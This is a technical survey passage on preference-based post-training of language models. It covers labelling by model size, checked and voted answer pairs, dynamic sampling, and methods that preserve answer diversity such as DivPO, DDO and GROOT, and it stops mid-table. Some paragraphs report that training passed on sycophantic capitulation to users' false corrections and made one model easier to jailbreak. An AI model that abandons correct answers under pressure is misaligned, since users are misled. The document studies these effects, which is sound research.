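For two pairs of models, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier only on the formatting of answers to school maths problems. It scored 83% for one pair and 100% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained OLMo 2 1B on its original judged data, which has answers from many models, and on five datasets with answers from two models each. The judged data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-model datasets lowered it by an average of 0.1 points.

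This contradicts Geng and colleagues' result for OLMo 2 7B, where preference pairs from two models worked as well as the judged data. The two studies used different student sizes, answering models and benchmarks, and the cause of the disagreement is unknown. The judged data had both a judge and more answering models. To separate their effects, Curci and colleagues built a dataset from nine models without a judge, using each model's general benchmark results to decide which answer to label as preferred.

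| Trained model | Average gain, two authors | Gain, nine authors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Using responses from more models improved three of the four trained models, but all four still scored well below models trained on the judged data. Using nine models also changes the quality gaps between paired responses, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

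Blank and colleagues found that size labels can pass on a trait that hardly appears in the data. They asked models factual questions and objected when the answer was correct. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B switched from its correct answer to a wrong one 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate was 35% after training on the size-labelled pairs alone, and 0.6% when their labels were reversed. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did.

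The likely source is Qwen3 32B, which gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving way wrongly. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't help. It remains unexplained how training on answers to unrelated prompts passes on the habit. Since larger models often give way more readily, a rule that always prefers the larger model will tend to select for this habit.

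Safety training may suffer in a similar way. Geng and colleagues' best model became easier to trick into harmful answers, and its average resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick than the 1.5B model, so training on pairs that prefer the 3B model's responses may have passed on this weakness. That can be only part of the reason, because training on Tülu 3's judged data also lowered resistance, to 79.1.

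None of this settles how varied the trained model's own answers are. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model lost little diversity at the DPO stage, but *Olmo 3* reports that its entropy was lower after DPO, meaning that it spread its probability over fewer continuations. Its pass@k on competition mathematics, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, was still higher after DPO than before for every k up to 32.

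## Checked and voted answers: when prompts stop yielding pairs

Developers can use model size to label responses to any prompt, but the labels are sometimes wrong. When a problem has a known answer, they can avoid most labelling errors by checking each sampled solution's final answer and pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. The pairs still contrast right with wrong even as the model improves. But a problem yields no pair if its samples are all correct or all incorrect, and all-correct problems become more common as training succeeds.

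### The chance that a problem yields a pair

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the developer draws n solutions independently. All n are correct with probability pⁿ, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one of each is therefore

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Accuracy on the problem | Chance of a pair, 8 samples | Chance of a pair, 30 samples | Samples needed for a 90% chance |
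|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 80% | 83% | 99.9% | 11 |
| 95% | 34% | 79% | 45 |
| 99% | 8% | 26% | 230 |

Hard problems also rarely yield pairs, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time also has an 8% chance of yielding a pair from eight samples, but the missing answer is the correct one. This is easier to fix because the developer can copy a solution from a textbook or prompt the model to try different approaches. On an easy problem, though, a wrong answer taken from elsewhere may contain a mistake that the model no longer makes.

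The number of problems that yield pairs depends on how a model's accuracy varies across problems, as well as on its average accuracy. If the model solves every problem 75% of the time, eight samples yield a pair on 90% of them. If it always solves half of the problems and solves the rest 50% of the time, its average is still 75%, but only about half of the problems yield a pair. Because the formula is concave in p, spreading accuracies around the same average can only lower the yield.

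### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. On GSM8K, each round had four steps:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and ignores the reasoning.
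3. Each problem contributes ten pairs, with solutions reused when one side runs out. The dataset's own solution joins the correct side, so a problem that the model never solves can still yield pairs.
4. The current model trains on the pairs, with a frozen copy of itself as the reference.

The loss for each pair adds a second term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

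Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the correct solution, and α sets the weight of the new term, which is an SFT loss on that solution. The term counteracts likelihood displacement by raising the correct solution's probability.

After one round on GSM8K, accuracy was 73.1% with the extra term and 61.8% without it. Ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the correct solutions during training, while DPO with the extra term raised it. Imitating the correct solutions without any DPO term reached only 65.2% and also made the incorrect solutions more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows the extra term as a single setting in TRL, an open-source training library.

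| Test accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | not run |
| MATH | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | not run |

On GSM8K, training for a second round on new answers from the updated model improved accuracy more than adding pairs from the old model. Accuracy was 73.1% after the first round. Doubling the number of pairs in that round raised it to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%.

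The supply of pairs shrank most clearly on ARC-Challenge, from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. Pang and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of incorrect answers. They took 20 pairs per question, so the third round's pairs came from only about 250 of the 7,700 training questions, even though they had raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for that round to get more mistakes.

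On GSM8K, the number of pairs stayed between 55,000 and 60,000, but this is a poor measure of supply because one incorrect solution could appear in all ten of a problem's pairs. Still, at ten pairs per problem, the model must have made a mistake on at least 5,500 problems in the fourth round, when accuracy rose by only half a point. So a lack of pairs can't be the whole reason progress slowed. The mistakes may have become less useful, since the higher temperature produced some that the model would rarely make otherwise.

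### Voting without an answer key

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO), Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) replaced the known answer with a majority vote. They sampled eight solutions to each problem from Llama 3 8B and counted how many reached each final answer. ScPO pairs a solution that has the most common answer, as the chosen response, with one that has the least common answer, as the rejected response. In the first round, it keeps a problem only if at least half of the samples agree on the most common answer.

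The loss is the one that Pang and colleagues used, multiplied by a weight:

$$w=\frac{v_w-v_l}{k}$$

Here v_w and v_l are the votes for the two answers and k is the number of samples. If one answer gets six of eight votes and the other gets one, the weight is 5/8. A tie gives a weight of zero. Removing the weighting lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.5 points after one round and 1.3 after two.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K after two rounds | MATH after two rounds |
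|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Separate reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Voting | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Known answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Known answers, with voting on generated problems | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Voting came within a point of the answer key on both tests. It also beat the reward model, even though that model's training data included problems from both datasets. The reward model ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one more often than voting did. Voting produced more ties, which do no harm.

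### When the majority is wrong

Voting works when mistakes scatter over many answers, but fails when the model keeps making the same one. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and of eight samples, five give 15, two give 18 and one gives 12. ScPO chooses a solution ending in 15 and rejects the only correct one, giving the pair a weight of 4/8. Training then makes the mistake more common. If seven samples give 15 in the next round, the weight rises to 6/8. Once all eight agree, the problem yields no pair and the mistake stays. Repeated mistakes are probably why majority voting lowered most Olmo 3 models' accuracy on TruthfulQA.

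A stricter vote gives more accurate labels but fewer pairs. Prasad and colleagues varied the vote threshold for one round on MATH. The margin in the table is the percentage of chosen answers that were correct minus the percentage of rejected answers that were correct.

| Votes needed to win | Pairs | Margin | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
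| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

At the best threshold, up to 43% of the chosen answers could have been wrong, although in many of those pairs the rejected answer was probably wrong too. The strictest threshold gave the cleanest pairs but hardly improved on the starting model's 14.5%.

A fixed threshold also becomes less informative because training makes the model agree with itself more often, whether or not it is right. Prasad and colleagues therefore raised the threshold in the second round to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. Even so, majority-answer accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH, while single-answer accuracy kept rising. The second round seems mainly to have taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, however, majority-answer accuracy rose in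 the second round. A third round with Llama 3 added less than half a point on either test.

### Writing new problems

The number of original GSM8K problems that yielded a usable pair fell from 5,300 in the first round to 1,400 in the second, partly because the threshold was higher and partly because the sampled answers now agreed on some problems. On MATH, the number rose from 600 to 1,200, because many problems had been too hard for any answer to win half the votes. Training can therefore increase the supply of pairs at first, as hard problems become moderately difficult, and reduce it later, as they become easy.

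To get more preference pairs, Prasad and colleagues sampled eight more solutions at a temperature of 1.2 when looking for rejected answers. They also had Llama 3 8B Instruct write new problems in the style of four examples. These new problems made up 5,100 of the 6,500 training problems in the second GSM8K round.

The new problems have no answer key, so their labels depend on voting even when the original problems have known answers. The method discards any new problem on which no answer gets enough votes. This removes unanswerable problems but also hard ones, so the training set drifts towards problems the model can already solve fairly consistently.

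### Moving samples to middling problems

*HS-STaR* keeps the total number of samples fixed but draws more of them for problems that are likely to yield a pair. In a pilot experiment, its developers drew 100 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5 3B. They classed problems with accuracy above 87.5% as easy and those below 12.5% as hard. Training only on the problems in between worked slightly better than training on all of them, while training only on easy or only on hard problems worked much worse.

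Drawing 100 solutions to every problem would take too much compute in normal use. With an average of eight samples per problem, *HS-STaR* draws three for every problem and divides the rest among those that seem moderately difficult. If 40% of problems qualify, each of them gets about 13 more samples, for a total of 16. For a problem with 80% accuracy, going from 8 samples to 16 raises the chance of a pair from 83% to 97% and roughly doubles the expected number of pairs.

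Three samples are a weak test of difficulty. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, all three answers will be correct 51% of the time, and the problem will look easy. The method also uses a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step of a solution. A problem counts as easy only if all three answers are correct and the reasoning scores well enough. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5 7B after three rounds.

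| Where the extra samples went | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equally to all problems | 45.7 |
| Easy problems | 44.2 |
| Hard problems | 42.2 |
| Middling problems, judged by accuracy alone | 46.8 |
| Middling problems, judged by accuracy and the reward model | 47.5 |
| Middling problems, judged from 100 samples each | 47.9 |

The idea doesn't depend on a reward model, since more than half of the gain remains when middling problems are identified by accuracy alone. The full method also uses a reward model to rank solutions before pairing them, though. The experiments don't show what happens when middling problems run out, because each round used 7,500 new problems from a very large collection and the model never returned to problems it had already learned to solve.

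### The same loss of signal in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checked answers runs into the same difficulty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and turns each answer's reward rᵢ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, each reward equals the mean, and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. A single exception is enough for the prompt to contribute again. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer, that answer's advantage is negative and 15 times as large in magnitude as each correct answer's.

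*DAPO* (2025), on a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept rising during training. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards these prompts and those whose answers are all wrong, then draws others until the batch is full. A batch has 512 prompts with 16 answers each, or 8,192 answers. If the model had a 95% chance of answering each prompt correctly on each try, filling a batch would take about 915 prompts. At 99%, it would take about 3,450 prompts and 55,000 answers.

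Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The developers found that training reached the same performance sooner with it. They also argue that the extra answers need not take much longer to generate, because the system spends most of its time waiting for the few longest ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, warns that the technique adds computation. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) built on the technique.

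Dynamic sampling keeps each batch full, but it can't make a solved problem useful again. With a fixed set of problems, training would increasingly concentrate on the few that still give mixed results.

### Higher accuracy with less variety

Rising accuracy can hide ways in which a model gets worse, a pattern Wu, Li and Liu (2025) call "self-improvement reversal" in *Progress or Regress?*. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. The first round was SFT on the dataset's own solutions. In later rounds, the models imitated their own correct answers, trained with DPO on their correct and incorrect answers, or alternated between the two methods.

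With DPO, Mistral 7B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 61.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K, from 73.4% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA and from 35.2% to 37.0% on the programming test MBPP. Gains generally levelled off or reversed after four or five rounds. Meanwhile, the answers became less varied in wording and meaning, and the GSM8K solutions used fewer distinct equations. Variety fell among both correct and incorrect answers, although DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than imitation did.

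Correct answers all have the same reward, so preference training wouldn't reduce the variety among them if it reached its optimum. One likely reason variety is still lost is that each round uses a limited number of samples. A rare method that doesn't appear in those samples gets no reinforcement, while the common methods do.

Wu and colleagues found that DPO, alone or alternating with imitation, worked best when more than half of the first model's sampled answers were correct. Below that level, imitation alone usually worked best. Mistral 7B on MATH was the one exception among 12 combinations of model and dataset. The pair-yield formula offers a partial explanation, because a hard problem with one correct sample can supply plenty of material for imitation, but DPO also needs that rare correct sample to form a pair.

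### Whether the model learned to solve new problems

Wu and colleagues also examined the problems that a later model solved with its single most probable answer but the first model did not. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

This is weak evidence on CommonsenseQA, because each question has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. It is more convincing in mathematics, where guessing rarely works. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, found a similar pattern after one round of DPO on checked pairs. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, but the share it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%.

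The evidence on generalisation is more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH. Imitation and the alternating method lowered accuracy on these problems, while DPO raised it. With Llama 2 70B, however, the alternating method raised accuracy on MATH.

They still count the DPO result as a reversal because the gap between easy and hard problems widened. They measure this gap as the difference between accuracy on the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. But this measure can rise even when the model improves on both levels. If accuracy goes from 50% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the measure rises from 80% to 82%. A wider gap therefore doesn't show that DPO made the model worse at hard problems.

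Olmo 3 Think's pass@k rose after DPO, which also limits the conclusion. Its preference pairs came from other models, so they could contain methods that the model would rarely have found by itself. The reversal may apply mainly to models that learn from their own answers.

### Adjusting the temperature between rounds

When responses become less varied, developers often sample at a higher temperature in later rounds. Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of DPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 after the third round and to 1.2 for the last. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math 7B on five benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Two models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 47.7 and 48.8. Tu and colleagues suspect the temperature schedule helped.

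*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures variety during training and adjusts the temperature accordingly. The method trains by imitation rather than on preference pairs. In the paper's baseline runs on MATH, Mistral 7B trained on its own correct answers solved 23.0% of problems in one attempt, compared with 17.0% after SFT on the dataset's solutions. With 32 attempts, it solved 57.2%, compared with 60.8% after SFT. The share of distinct equations in its correct answers also fell sharply. Filtering solutions with a process reward model as well as the answer key prevented most of that fall.

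Before each round, B-STaR tries several temperatures and reward-model thresholds on 600 problems. It picks the combination with the highest average balance score:

$$\min\left(\frac{c}{c^*},1\right)\times\frac{c}{s}$$

For each problem, s is the number of solutions that pass the filter, c is the number of different correct solutions among them, and c\* is the number the developer wants. If the target is four and four solutions pass, three of them correct and different, the score is 3/4 × 3/4, or 0.56. The first factor is higher when the settings produce enough different correct solutions, and the second is higher when they let few wrong ones through.

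The chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth. Compared with fixed settings under the same reward model, the method raised accuracy from 46.8% to 53.8% on GSM8K and from 23.2% to 27.8% on MATH. It also raised the share of MATH problems solved within 32 attempts from 62.6% to 67.2%, so it improved exploration as well as single answers. Adjusting only the temperature gave most of the gain on GSM8K but less than half of it on MATH.

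The balance score would also have to count useful mistakes before it could guide preference training. A problem gets the maximum score if the model produces enough different correct solutions and no incorrect ones, but such a problem yields no preference pair.

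## Selecting and sampling for variety: DivPO and GROOT

A higher temperature produces more varied answers, but developers leave most of that variety unused if they pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They can instead choose pairs by a rule that favours unusual answers, as DivPO does. They can also change the training loss, or have the model plan several different approaches before it answers, as GROOT does.

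### Rare good answers against common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which changes only how DPO's training pairs are selected. DivPO scores a pool of answers to each prompt. Answers within a threshold ρ of the highest score form the chosen pool, and those within ρ of the lowest form the rejected pool, where ρ is a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. DivPO then pairs the rarest answer in the chosen pool with the most common answer in the rejected pool.

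In this invented example, a model has written six titles for a story about a lighthouse. A lower log-probability means a rarer answer.

| Answer | Score | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 |
| B | 9 | −5 |
| C | 7.5 | −12 |
| D | 5.5 | −15 |
| E | 2 | −7 |
| F | 0 | −14 |

The usual rule would choose A and reject F. With ρ at 30%, the chosen pool holds A, B and C, and the rejected pool holds E and F, so DivPO chooses C and rejects E. Answer D is the rarest but not good enough for the chosen pool. If ρ were 50%, D would be in that pool and DivPO would choose it instead of C.

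A larger ρ therefore brings in more unusual answers but narrows the quality gap, here from 10 points to 5.5 and then 3.5. The rule also changes which mistakes the model unlearns. The model hardly ever writes anything like F, so E is probably the more useful answer to reject.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways to measure rarity. One uses the model's own probability for the answer, as above. Another counts how often the answer's words appear in the rest of the pool. For the third, they asked a much larger language model to pick the most and least unusual answers.

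### Where a simple rule is enough

DivPO's first test needed no reward model for training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person and give their first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON. A short program can check the format, and every valid output counts as equally good. Both pools therefore contain all the valid outputs, and each pair has a rare persona as the preferred response and a common one as the rejected response. Extra pairs, in which a valid output is preferred to an invalid one, teach the model the format.

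The table shows the number of different values per valid output, averaged over the three attributes, from 10,000 attempts. The DivPO rows use word frequency.

| Training | Different values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO with new answers at every step | 8.5% | nearly 100% |
| DivPO on a fixed dataset | 45.0% | 98.7% |
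| DivPO with new answers at every step | 54.1% | 99.8% |

In their abstract, Lanchantin and colleagues describe DivPO's personas as 45.6% more diverse. That number is the difference in percentage points between the two methods that use new answers. DivPO's percentage is more than six times the other method's.

The percentages also make DPO on a fixed dataset look worse than it was. When asked for 10,000 personas, the starting model produced 4,551 valid outputs with about 1,390 different first names, while the DPO model produced 9,925 with about 2,280. When training used new answers at every step, however, DPO produced only about 1,160 different names and DivPO about 5,190.

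New answers probably help DivPO because they keep its measure of rarity up to date. On a fixed dataset, a name that was rare at the start stays on the chosen side even after training has made it common, whereas with new answers it moves to the rejected side.

The same rule could produce pairs from some of the prompts that otherwise yield none because every sampled answer is correct. A developer could pair a rare correct solution with a common correct one. Such a pair would preserve variety but would not teach the model which answers are right.

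### The cost of variety in story keywords

The second test asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. No program can judge those answers, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model, ArmoRM, to score 100 answers per title. They measured an answer's rarity by how unlikely the language model was to generate it. They then counted the different words in 16 answers from each trained model, out of a possible 80, and used ArmoRM to compare the answers with the starting model's.

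| Training | Different words | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8 | |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

DivPO's 74.6% gain in diversity over DPO comes at ρ = 30%, where its win rate is 16 points lower, although the abstract calls the win rates similar. At ρ = 10%, the win rate matches DPO's, but the number of different words rises by only 10%. DivPO still gave more variety at the same quality than changing DPO's β or the starting model's temperature. However, ArmoRM scores were used both to select the training pairs and to evaluate the results, so "quality" here means a high score from one reward model.

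For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" in 11 of its 16 answers and "global" in 10. The DivPO model used no word more than five times, and it used 58 different words compared with DPO's 31. Both sets of answers had the same average ArmoRM score, although some of DivPO's words, such as "amulet" and "ennui", have little obvious connection to the title.

Lanchantin and colleagues also had the original Llama model write one-paragraph stories from each model's keywords. Sixteen stories contained 814 different words with DivPO's keywords at ρ = 30%, compared with 766 with the starting model's and 708 with DPO's. This count measures variety of wording, which could come from different plots or from telling the same plot with a larger vocabulary.

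### Which two answers to take from a large pool

Xiao and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest and found that sampling more answers didn't reliably produce better training pairs. As they went from 5 samples to 200, results on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or fell for all four models they tested. Sampling more answers raises the best score and lowers the worst. The training loss on these pairs was the lowest of the six kinds they tracked, which suggests that the pairs were too easy to tell apart. An answer that comes last out of 200 is also one the model rarely writes, so learning to avoid it may not change much.

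Each of the 21 pairings tested took its chosen and rejected answers from set positions in the reward distribution. The best pairings usually had a chosen answer near the top and a rejected answer about two standard deviations below the mean. The final rule chooses the highest-reward answer of all n and rejects the lowest-reward answer of five picked at random.

With 400 samples per prompt, this rule gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual highest-against-lowest rule. But an earlier study reached 48.2% with the usual rule and only five samples. The new rule therefore mostly avoids the harm from extra samples, and gains little from using 80 times as many.

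Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five responses as a stand-in for one whose reward is two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme.

These rules need a score for every answer. When people do the labelling, it is cheaper to pick two promising answers first and label only those, which is what Jinnai and Honda do with their method, AEPO. Write u(a, b) for the similarity in meaning between answers a and b, and s(a) for the average similarity of a to the rest of the pool. AEPO picks the two answers that maximise

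$$s(a)+s(b)-\lambda\,u(a,b)$$

The first two terms favour typical answers, on the theory that these tend to be good. The last term favours pairs whose members differ. Suppose two near-duplicates both have s = 0.8 and a similarity of 0.95, while another pair has s = 0.8 and 0.7 and a similarity of 0.5. The near-duplicates score higher when λ is 0 (1.6 against 1.5) but lower when λ is 1 (0.65 against 1.0).

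Jinnai and Honda sampled 128 answers per prompt and had a reward model label only two of them. When the two were chosen at random, the trained model beat its starting point in 57.1% of comparisons. Choosing typical answers lowered this to 55.3% when the selection ignored how much the two differed (λ = 0), and raised it to 60.3% when it also favoured pairs that differed (λ = 1). With a second judge, the advantage over random pairs was smaller, at 57.0% against 55.5%. Favouring typical answers could also hurt on questions where the model usually makes the same mistake, as majority voting does.

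The measure of pair quality in *DCRM* points the other way and favours similar answers:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\tfrac12}{e+p+1}$$

The numerator grows with the difference between the two rewards. In the denominator, e is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with a reward difference of 0.03, 250 edits and p = 50 scores 50% higher than one with a difference of 0.04, 500 edits and p = 100. The first pair scores higher despite its smaller reward difference because its answers are closer in both wording and log-probability.

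Across the trained models in *DCRM*, the dataset's average on this measure correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Picking the pair with the highest value from an existing pool also improved training. For Llama 3.2 1B's own answers, this cut the average number of edits from 434 to 356, while the average reward difference fell only from 0.042 to 0.036.

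AEPO's preference for dissimilar answers can be reconciled with DCRM's preference for similar ones. AEPO selects answers before anyone knows which is better, and dissimilar answers are more likely to have a clear winner. DCRM starts from known rewards, so any further difference between the texts is likely to be noise. Too much similarity can be harmful, though, since Razin and colleagues found that training on some pairs of similar answers lowers the chosen answer's probability. Neither the AEPO study nor the DCRM study measured whether the trained model's answers became more varied.

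### Changing the target for agents

Variety matters for agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions, because an agent that has learned only one way to reach its goal can't recover when that way fails. Two methods for agents change the training objective without changing how pairs are chosen.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, add a bonus for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. Their method is called EntroPO. With γ as the weight of the KL penalty and λ as the weight of the bonus, the best possible model is

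$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda)}\;e^{\,r(x,y)/(\gamma+\lambda)}$$

If two correct solutions have the same reward, the ordinary optimum leaves their odds unchanged. EntroPO raises the odds to the power γ/(γ + λ), which is less than 1, so the rarer solution's share grows. Yu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and λ to 0.01, which gives a power of 0.91. Odds of 9 to 1 become 7.4 to 1, so the common solution's share falls only from 90% to 88%.

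The bonus also affects which pairs get the most weight at the start of training. If the correct solution's log-probability is 100 lower than the incorrect one's, the weight starts at 73% instead of DPO's usual 50%. Rare correct solutions therefore get more weight, but so do long ones, because a long sequence of tokens has a lower probability whether or not its idea is unusual.

Yu and colleagues trained agents to fix bugs in real software, using unit tests to label each attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems, Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 37.7% before training, 43.8% after SFT and 49.8% after training with the DPO version of EntroPO. When the agent made 16 attempts and a selection procedure picked one, it solved 57.7%. EntroPO's lead over the same method without the entropy bonus grew with the number of attempts, as expected if the attempts were more varied. Raising the temperature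 did not reproduce the gain.

The selection procedure makes the 16-attempt score harder to interpret. A trained model filters out poor attempts, and the procedure then prefers the attempt with the most steps. On a related benchmark, Yu and colleagues prefer the attempt with the fewest steps. They justify this by differences in benchmark quality, but also by what they observed.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, set an explicit target for the odds between two successes. Their method, DDO, first collects different continuations from the same point in a task:

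1. The developers take a successful run and reset the environment to a point partway through it.
2. An expert model with 122 billion parameters proposes different actions from that point and plays each one through to the end.
3. The environment reports whether each branch succeeded.
4. For a success paired with a failure, the loss is that of DPO. For two successes, the loss is lowest when their odds equal the reference model's odds raised to the power α.

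Ko and colleagues set α to 0.5. The target for odds of 9 to 1 is then 3 to 1, which lowers the common branch's share from 90% to 75%. DDO and EntroPO apply the same operation to equally good answers, but DDO applies it much more strongly. Setting α to 0, which makes the target odds equal, worked less well.

The table gives averages for Qwen3 1.7B over two grid-based games and a simulated online shop. Strategy coverage is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

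| Training | Success rate | Strategy coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66% | 0.36 |
| SFT, then DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| SFT, then DivPO's rule with frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| SFT, then DivPO's rule with model probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| SFT, then DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

The DivPO rows show that DivPO's selection rule can run on success and failure alone, without a reward model. It had little effect here, possibly because it selects only one success from each point in a task, while DDO compares all the successes at that point.

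Coverage rises with the success rate, even if an agent's successes are no more varied. Dividing coverage by the success rate shows that DDO found roughly as many strategies per success as the SFT model and more than the DPO model. DDO therefore seems to have improved the agent while preserving, rather than increasing, the variety of its strategies. Raising the DPO model's temperature to 1.5 brought its coverage to 0.39, but its success rate was only 67%.

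Ko and colleagues also tested whether the alternatives were useful. In one of the games, they changed one action midway through a successful run and let the agent continue. The DDO agent still succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO agent.

Both methods depend on outside help. DDO needs an expert to play out its branches and an environment that developers can reset exactly. Some of EntroPO's training attempts came from a stronger model, GLM-4.5. Neither study repeated the cycle of sampling and training, so it is unknown whether the extra variety lasts over several rounds.

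### Listing approaches before solving

Two programs can differ in wording, such as their variable names, or in approach, as when one sorts a list and the other looks items up in a table. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly often produces only differences in wording. Raising the temperature changes individual tokens but not necessarily the approach.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, therefore have the model choose an approach before it writes a solution. They compare two ways to get a set of approaches:

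- Verbalized Sampling, an existing prompting method, asks the model to list several possibilities with an estimated probability for each. Gurung and colleagues apply it to approaches instead of full answers.
- GROOT, their own method, asks the model to draw up a tree of decisions and pick several different paths through it. Any two paths must part at some decision that the model considers important.

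For the problem of finding two numbers in a list with a given sum, a GROOT tree might first split on whether to sort the list. The sorted branch might split again into a binary search and a scan from both ends, and the unsorted branch into a lookup table and a check of every pair, giving four paths in total.

The model then solves the problem once for each approach. The prompt includes the approach as a hidden instruction, and the model has to reason as if it had come up with the approach itself. A filter removes solutions that mention the instruction. Training uses only the original problem and the solution, so the trained model doesn't need the list or tree.

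Gurung and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Given four attempts at each of 1,833 such problems, the model solved 42 with ordinary sampling, 60 with the temperature raised to 1.5, and 155 with GROOT.

They also varied the temperature separately for planning and for solving. Raising GROOT's planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the average number of problems solved from 146 to 169. Raising the solving temperature helped only up to 1.0, and at 2.0 the average fell to 141.

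### Gains on rarely solved problems

Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions using supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. Most runs used the correct solutions, while others used only the incorrect ones. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks not used in training, again counting only problems that the starting model rarely solved.

| Training data | Attempts per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
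|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
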